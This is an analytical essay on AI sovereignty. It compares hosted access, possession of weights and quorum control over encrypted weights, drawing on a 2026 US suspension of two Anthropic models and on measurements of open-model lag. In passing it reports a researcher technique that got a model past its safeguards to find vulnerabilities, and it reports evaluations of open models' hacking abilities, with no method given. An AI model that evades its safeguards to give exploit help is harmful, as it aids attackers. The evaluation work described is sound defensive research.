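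In 2025, AI Singapore, a national programme, built version 4 of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Google's open Gemma 3. Later that year it released another model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Indian start-up Sarvam, which the government had chosen to build a national model, released a model in May 2025 based on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small. In February 2026 it presented larger models that it had trained from scratch. Swiss universities also trained their model, Apertus, from scratch and released it in September 2025 in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

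OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, has offered localised versions of ChatGPT since May 2025. That September, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector. The service, planned for 2026, would run in an SAP subsidiary's data centres on Microsoft's cloud technology.

| Approach | Example | What the state keeps if supply ends |
|---|---|---|
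| Open weights, adapted | SEA-LION; Sarvam's 2025 model | The adapted model, its data and its tests, but no new base models |
| Own model | Apertus; Sarvam's 2026 models | The model and the ability to train another, if it still has chips |
| Localised hosted service | OpenAI for Countries; the German service | Its documents, instructions and examples |

Hosting the service inside the country does not by itself raise its rank in the table, because a German operator could run the machines and still be unable to use the models after a break, depending on who controls the software and the keys.

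SEA-LION is the best evidence that data matter more than adapted weights. Its developers have switched base models several times, between American and Chinese suppliers, and kept their regional data and test suite. If one supplier stopped releasing open models, they could move to another. The drawback is lower capability, since these bases have about 30 billion parameters and Mistral Large 4 has 35 times as many. A programme could now adapt Large 4, but it would need much more hardware to train and serve it.

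## Hosted access and possession as protection against cutoff

States that build on open models, as Singapore does, give up some capability so that nobody can switch their model off. States that use the best models as a hosted service get more capability but can lose access. This happened in June 2026, when a US order led the American company Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

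A supplier's power to revoke access to a model in response to misuse also lets it cut off a legitimate user. If it can stop a ministry from using a model without the ministry's consent, it can do so at any time and for any reason. Without that power, the supplier has no remedy when it learns that the ministry is using the model to design a weapon. Better cryptography does not help, because no chip or protocol can determine whether a stop is justified.

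States can still choose who may stop use and by what procedure. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three members can stop the model, so the supplier must persuade two others before it can act against misuse, and the recipient keeps the model unless three members stop it. Each side gets less than it wanted, and how much less depends on who the other members are, what evidence they ask for and how fast they decide.

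### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

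At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

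The order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans' access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software could lose service even if all their staff were American.

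The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

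Most of the public evidence about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told members of Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that when they asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

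The G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended and met the French president. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that the leaders who met President Trump and the AI companies did not discuss the order, and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Attending the summit did not help Canada and five of America's closest European and Asian allies, whose citizens were locked out at the time.

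On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed barred. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a preview for partners the government had approved, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

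The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless programming requests. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

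RUSI expects the suspension to strengthen the push for home-grown models, since it showed that allies can lose a frontier model overnight. The European Commission had just announced a package of technological sovereignty measures, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such plans will bring full independence.

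### Whether it could happen again

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to a hosted model was new, and lawyers doubt that the law allows it.

Their doubt is based on the difference between hosted access and possession. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. US rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and regulators have said that potential access alone is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014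 BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export.

Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract much of a model from its answers. But the export rules already cover a similar case, as the Harvard essay explains. Giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from it to something like its source code.

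The letter's legal grounds were also odd because one of them concerns military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national worldwide. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The US government's authority over remote access was still unclear in November, when the law firm WilmerHale discussed a related rule in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

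The government does not seem to have given up the power. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its new models, quick reports of significant ways around its safeguards, and dedicated staff and computing power for joint work. It announced no promise from the government in return. Bove describes another shutdown as a risk to the company's plans to sell shares to the public. No second suspension of a released model appears to have become public, though the letters are confidential.

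### Export rules on the weights themselves

While the government was restricting answers from a hosted model, it had no working control written for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had placed one on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

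The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ per second at best, so training such a model would take one chip some 3,200 years, or 10,000 chips nearly four months. Sending the weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The control left out published weights and smaller closed models, and a licence exception was available for some transfers, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. But it also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the company used advanced chips made with American technology.

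The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not remove the category for model weights, 4E091, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those eighteen months, the rule still formally applied to companies that wanted to share their weights with an ally.

Removing the category does not free weights from export controls. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, which gives BIS a much firmer legal basis for controlling possession than hosted access. BIS could therefore send a letter the day before a planned transfer requiring a licence for it. After the transfer, it could only forbid the recipient to pass the weights on.

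For a quorum, releasing the key would be the legally decisive step. Since 2016, US export regulations have generally not treated sending properly encrypted technology abroad as an export, but they require authorisation to hand over the means to decrypt it if the technology itself would need authorisation. An American member might therefore be able to keep an encrypted copy of the weights in every capital without a licence, but need one to contribute its key share.

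### The June order under other arrangements

Suppose that a foreign ministry had relied on Fable 5 on 12 June. The order would have affected it differently depending on how it got the model:

| Arrangement | Could the US government alone have stopped the ministry? | What the ministry would have relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, and it did | The supplier and its government |
| Hosted access with a treaty promise | Yes, by breaking or suspending the treaty | The value of the treaty to the United States |
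| Hosting in the ministry's country | Yes, if an American company ran the service or renewed the keys | Whoever held the keys |
| Sealed copies under a 5-of-7 quorum | No, unless two other members agreed | At least five other members, and chips that nobody had broken |
| Possession | No | Its own chips and engineers |

A treaty could have obliged the United States to give, say, 30 days' notice and written reasons. Anthropic would still have had to obey the letter, so the ministry would have kept its access only if the government had honoured the treaty. Governments often do, because they want other states to honour theirs. But trade treaties usually let a state set aside its obligations when it needs to protect national security, which was the reason for the June order. A treaty meant to prevent such a cutoff would have to limit that exception, for example by capping an emergency stop at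 a few days.

Microsoft has also promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations there, according to RUSI. But a company that sues its own government still has to obey the order unless a judge blocks it. The Legion suit came 11 days after the order, and by then any customer who could not do without the model had been forced to replace it.

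Moving the machines into the ministry's own country would not have helped if Anthropic had operated them, because the order bound the company and most of the local staff would have been foreign nationals. If a local company had run the model inside sealed chips, with a 24-hour lease on the keys that only Anthropic could renew, the model would have stopped by Saturday evening. If the local company had instead held the keys itself and been willing to defy Washington, the model would have kept running.

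Suppose the seven G7 countries had each held a key share, with a quorum of five, and several had hosted sealed copies. Washington could have withheld its share and ordered Anthropic to stop helping, but the other six would still have had enough shares. To stop the model, the United States would have had to persuade two of them that the Amazon report was serious, and on Anthropic's account of that report, it might well have failed. The copies on American soil would have shut down, and American users would have lost access unless another member had served them from abroad.

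If the ministry had held the weights, the order would not have affected it. But it is very unlikely that anyone would have given it these weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, and much of the difference between them comes from classifiers that run beside the weights. A ministry with plaintext weights could leave the classifiers out, so giving it Fable 5 would have come close to giving it Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. The models were also only three days old, so a state that had negotiated for weights would more likely have held an older model.

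### The case for possession

People who favour possession argue that every other guarantee depends on someone else's future decisions. The June order supports this argument. The United States cut off its closest allies on a Friday evening, without warning and, as far as Anthropic could tell, over a minor flaw. The supplier opposed the cutoff but could not prevent it, so the ministry could have lost the model even if it had chosen the most reliable company.

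A government is least likely to keep a promise of access in a serious crisis, when the recipient most needs the model. A state that already has the weights does not have to guess how its supplier will behave in a war. The supplier also cannot raise its price by threatening to end access, as it could with the ministry that had spent millions adapting a hosted model.

Possessing the weights protects a state less than this suggests, because the state also needs chips, and the United States is extending its control over them. The November rule requires a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. A Singaporean agency that possessed a model could run it on the chips it had, but would need American permission to buy more.

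The same rule also applies to chips already outside the United States. It targets data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of a rating called total processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre abroad with chips already installed may need a new US authorisation if it starts to serve such customers. The rule does not target ministries in allied countries, but through it the US government now claims some control over how foreigners use hardware they have bought.

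A legal claim on chips is weaker than an off switch because the chips keep working if their owner ignores the rule. A government already in conflict with Washington may ignore it. That government would then have trouble getting replacements, so a national service would shrink as machines failed.

The state also needs engineers, because the supplier of a hosted model does much more than run it. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and trained the new classifier in about two weeks. A state with its own copy would have to detect abuse by its own officials and fix weaknesses itself. Some states could do this, but those with the fewest alternatives to a foreign supplier are probably the least able to.

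The state would also get no updates, so newer models would overtake the one it had. Supporters can fairly answer that an ageing model is much better than none, and that a year of uninterrupted use gives a state time to find another supplier. That is a good reason to hold the weights of some model, but a weaker reason to insist on the best one, since the supplier is more likely to refuse and misuse would do more harm.

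### The case for revocable access under shared control

The opposing argument is that a supplier that can never stop the use of a model will share only models it is prepared to see misused, so recipients who insist on possession will get weaker ones. Revocable access also lets the supplier correct mistakes. The Amazon researchers found their technique within days of the release, after thousands of hours of testing had missed it. The flaw seems to have been small, but a supplier that had handed over plaintext weights could not have fixed a large one.

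Sharing the power to stop is meant to keep this benefit while preventing a single government from acting on impulse. In June, it would have forced the United States to show its evidence to somebody. The worry concerned one kind of cybersecurity request, and the eventual remedy was to filter those requests. Members who controlled the program around the model could have added that filter, or suspended only cybersecurity work, and left the tax office and the hospitals running.

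Sceptics can reply that the other members are not independent of the strongest one. The United States supplies their chips and guarantees the security of most of them, so it could press them to vote its way. If each of the other six independently had a 30% chance of giving in, the United States would get the two votes it needed 58% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would get them only 11% of the time. A quorum therefore protects recipients well if the United States acts on a whim, but poorly if it is determined to get its way.

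Lowering the quorum would raise the number of members needed to stop the model. With a 4-of-7 quorum, Washington would need three allies. If each of the other six members had a 30% chance of siding with it, it would get at least three 26% of the time. But any four members could then secretly assemble the weights, which gives the supplier a reason not to join.

That ability to assemble the weights also protects recipients. If the supplier cut off the group without good cause, five other members could pool their shares and take permanent possession of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier would gain 10 from an unjustified cutoff and lose 100 if members took possession. It would then expect a net loss from the cutoff if it thought the chance of that response was above 10%. The threat gives recipients some of the security of possession while the weights stay encrypted. It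 works only while the supplier believes it, and a supplier that thought recipients too likely to take possession would never have shared the model.

Another difficulty is that a dangerous flaw may need a response within hours. The G7 leaders did not discuss the June order when they met the following week. The group could let any single member pause the model for 72 hours, after which it would start again unless three members voted to extend the pause. Under that rule, a pause that began with the June letter would have ended at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June. To prevent members from pausing the model in turn, the group could limit each to one pause every three months. The seven members could still stop the model for a total of 21 days in that period, slightly longer than the June suspension, so the group might prefer to require two members to agree to a pause.

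It would help to agree beforehand on what counts as a reason for a cutoff. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for scoring techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would measure how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if, as Anthropic reports, weaker models could do the same things. Members could adopt such a scale and have their own testers apply it, because a supplier will tend to score its own flaws too leniently and a rival will tend to score them too harshly.

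Published rules would also let members challenge a decision. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, publicly sets out when its regulators may demand information from a developer or test its model. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 instead uses a classified threshold to decide which new models the government should see first. RUSI objects that outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying such a threshold fairly. In a group of states, the members unable to check this would include the recipients.

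No group of states has such an arrangement, but open models are available today. A state can use the strongest models through a service that others may stop, and keep the weights of a weaker model, with enough chips to run its essential services, in case they do. Users of Fable 5 who could switch to another model in June lost some quality for 19 days, while those who had built their systems around it alone lost the service. The value of a fallback depends on how far it has fallen behind the strongest models by the time a state needs it.

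## How fast released weights lose their value

A state that obtains a model's weights can keep them for good, but newer models will overtake that model. This suggests a reason to worry less about permanence. If equally capable models would be common within a year anyway, the quorum loses little by being unable to take the weights back.

The argument holds for a model's competitive value, the advantage of having a better model than others, which falls whenever a better one appears. It does not hold for the model's absolute value, meaning what it can do for its holder, which does not fall. A model that drafts good tax letters today will draft them equally well in 2030, although it will lack information about recent events. A model that can break into a badly defended network will still be able to do so if the network stays as it is.

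### How long a leading model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, rates models on an index that combines scores on more than 50 tests. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 about 159. To measure how long models lead, Epoch AI listed every model that beat all earlier ones on release and counted the days until the next such model came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since then, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

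The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, by only half a point, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5's score runs from 147 to 156. According to Epoch AI, counting only clear improvements would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

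For a quorum, how soon anyone can download a model as good as the one it decrypted matters more than how soon a better closed model appears, because a closed model's weights stay with its developer. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on an index of test results. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They did not count the closed model as clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

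A stricter rule, that the open model must have the higher score outright, gives a lag of six months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. No closed model had scored higher until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 153. Counting from the day before that release, Kimi K2.6 started out 154 days behind. The lag then grew by a day every day, and would have reached 192 days by 28 May unless a better open model had appeared.

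The lag may be even longer than six months. Edwards and Emberson suspect that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and they note that closed companies do not always release their best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked for such tuning by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on tests that nobody outside could have trained on. The model matched American models released about two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI found a lag of about eight months on a set of tests it had fixed in advance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

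CAISI's overall ratings illustrate what such a lag means. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so their odds differ by a factor of about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

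*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. But private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and errors in those companies' setups sometimes make the models look worse.

Later measurements vary just as widely. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from the previous December. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Yet it scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company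 Artificial Analysis, against 65 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Raschka also put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December, so Ergo had apparently matched Fable 5's score. If so, an open model took less than six months to equal, on that one measure, the model that the US government barred foreigners from using in June.

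It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fits a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the lag would reach zero on that date. When Dborin repeated this on 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days on the predicted date fits the second result better.

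### What the same ability costs later

A model also loses competitive value when others sell the same ability for less. To measure this, one has to hold the ability fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so in July 2026 by counting only tasks that both of the models it was comparing solved every time. The prices below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

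| Closed model | Cost per task | Similar open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | $6.12 |

One price fell by a factor of 45 in five months, and the other fell by a factor of 2.5 in four months. These rates differ too much to give a reliable single rate of decline. They are also based on advertised prices, which a company can set below its costs to win customers.

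DeepSeek apparently lowered its prices while its model was being compared with others. In May, CAISI listed DeepSeek's cheapest rate as $0.0145 per million tokens, so 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45. In July, AISI estimated $1.19 for a run of that length. In October, the Chinese developer MiniMax claimed to have cut its costs by 70%, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

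Closed developers also offer cheaper models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek's anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. A supplier that refused to release its weights would therefore not keep its old price for long, because even its own smaller models would undercut it.

The amount of hardware needed for a given ability also falls. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). A chip embargo therefore does less each year to restrict any particular ability, as long as somebody publishes the smaller models.

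### What an old model can still do

A fast decline in value reassures a supplier worried about losing customers more than one worried about misuse. AISI found that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like one released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The lag is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards or monitoring.

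AISI warns against applying these figures to other capabilities. The figures also don't predict whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A newer estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind.

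Kimi K3 is an example of a model that is behind the best but still dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far weaker than the leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

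An attacker can try many targets and needs to break into only one. If one attempt in ten succeeded, an attacker who tried 22 similar networks would have a 90% chance of breaking into at least one. Ten runs are too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Still, Kimi K3's weights will retain the ability it showed that day, even after better models are released.

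How long such an ability remains harmful depends on the defences against it. For hacking, part of the harm declines as software companies, helped by newer models, repair the flaws that an old model can find. But repairs spread slowly. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had been published for Firefox, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

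Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, change even more slowly, so a model that could help somebody make such a weapon would stay dangerous for years after losing its commercial value.

The marginal risk of a particular decryption, meaning the harm it adds, can end sooner if an equally dangerous model becomes available for anyone to download.

### A half-life beside a constant harm

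A simple model puts the two kinds of value together. Suppose that being the only holder of a model is worth V₀ to its supplier when the model is new, and that this advantage halves every h months. After t months it is worth

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Let V₀ be 100 and h be 4 months. Nobody appears to have measured this half-life, and four months simply borrows the lag of open models as a stand-in. Suppose also that releasing the weights carries an expected harm of 10, whenever the release happens:

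| Months after launch | Competitive loss | Expected harm | Total cost of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 8 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 12 | 12.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |

After about 17 months, the competitive loss is below 5. The total cost never falls below 10, because waiting does nothing about the harm.

Whether the supplier should ever release the weights depends on what it gains. If a grateful ally is worth B to the supplier and the harm is D, release pays once V(t) is no more than B − D. That happens at t = h × log₂(V₀ / (B − D)), provided that B is larger than D. With a gain of 20:

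| Half-life | Expected harm | When release pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 | After 13 months |
| 8 months | 10 | After 27 months |
| 4 months | 15 | After 17 months |
| 4 months | 20 or more | Never |

Doubling the half-life doubles the wait, while doubling the harm rules out release altogether. A supplier that argues about how fast its model will age rather than what it can do may be focusing on the less important number. If an equally dangerous open model appeared in month 7 and the added harm fell to zero, the benefits of release would outweigh the harm after about nine months.

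A real advantage would fall in steps as rivals appeared, and its size would depend on who obtained the weights. An American supplier might care most about a leak to China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Weights that leaked on launch day might therefore save China about seven months. A leak after 15 months would probably save it no time, unless the weights contained some skill in which Chinese models were unusually weak.

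### Ageing weights in a bargain

In the example, the supplier is willing to hand over the weights after 13 months. But if open models are four to eight months behind, the recipient could by then have downloaded something better for free. By the time the supplier loses little from release, the weights are therefore of limited use to most recipients.

Some recipients would still want the old weights. A ministry that had invested in an adapter could keep using it with its own copy of the model, even after the model had fallen behind. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or retire the model. Other governments might trust a year-old model from an ally more than a new one from a rival. A supplier could promise to give these states each model's weights when it stops hosting the model, unless the model's abilities are too dangerous to share.

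How quickly released weights lose their value depends on the task. A tax office can keep using an old model as long as its work stays the same, but old weights protect a military cyber unit less each month because its opponents will use newer models. States worry about a cutoff mainly in a conflict, so having the weights gives them the least lasting protection in the work where they would need it most.

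A supplier cannot recall released weights, but it can exploit their loss of value by refusing to supply the next model, which is a weaker form of revocation. The refusal has no effect on the first day, but its effect grows as the recipient's copy ages. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, a recipient that started level with the frontier would be 8 points behind after about six months.

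The effect then stops growing, because 8 points was also the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A recipient further behind than that could switch to the best open model. Withholding successors therefore sets a recipient back by roughly the gap between the newest closed model and the newest open one, and the recipient must also pay to switch. A state that relies on hosted access would lose much more in a full cutoff, but withholding successors can still influence a government that wants to keep up.

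Free alternatives weaken the threat further. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A supplier has the most influence over a recipient that needs the few abilities in which open models are far behind.

### What could break the trend

This assumes that better models keep coming and someone keeps publishing them. If the leading companies stopped releasing new models, perhaps under an agreement to slow down, a decrypted model would remain among the best. The recipient's protection would last, and the supplier would have no newer model to withhold. Open developers would probably catch up after some months, though more slowly than now if they had relied on distilling newer closed models.

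If open releases stopped while frontier development continued, the decrypted weights would fall behind the frontier as usual, but nobody could download a replacement. A leak would then add to the danger for years, because no equally capable model would be freely available. A recipient refused a successor would also lose more every month, and the loss would not stop at 8 points.

Open releases show early signs of slowing. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay is short compared with a lag of several months, and limited access to chips could matter more. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Z.ai has reportedly delayed its later releases because tighter American rules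 have made it harder to rent advanced chips in Asia. Closed companies have also improved their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag, which Mozilla put at three to six months in September, could grow to nine months.

These pressures mainly affect Chinese developers, who have published most of the leading open models. Mistral and Amazon could fill part of the gap if they kept releasing weights.

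A sudden jump in ability could also break the trend, because the average lag is a poor guide to how long it takes to copy something new. Governments would be most likely to halt releases after such a jump, because the new models would frighten them. If a quorum had decrypted one of those models before the halt, expecting it to be ordinary within a year, the released model would stay exceptional.
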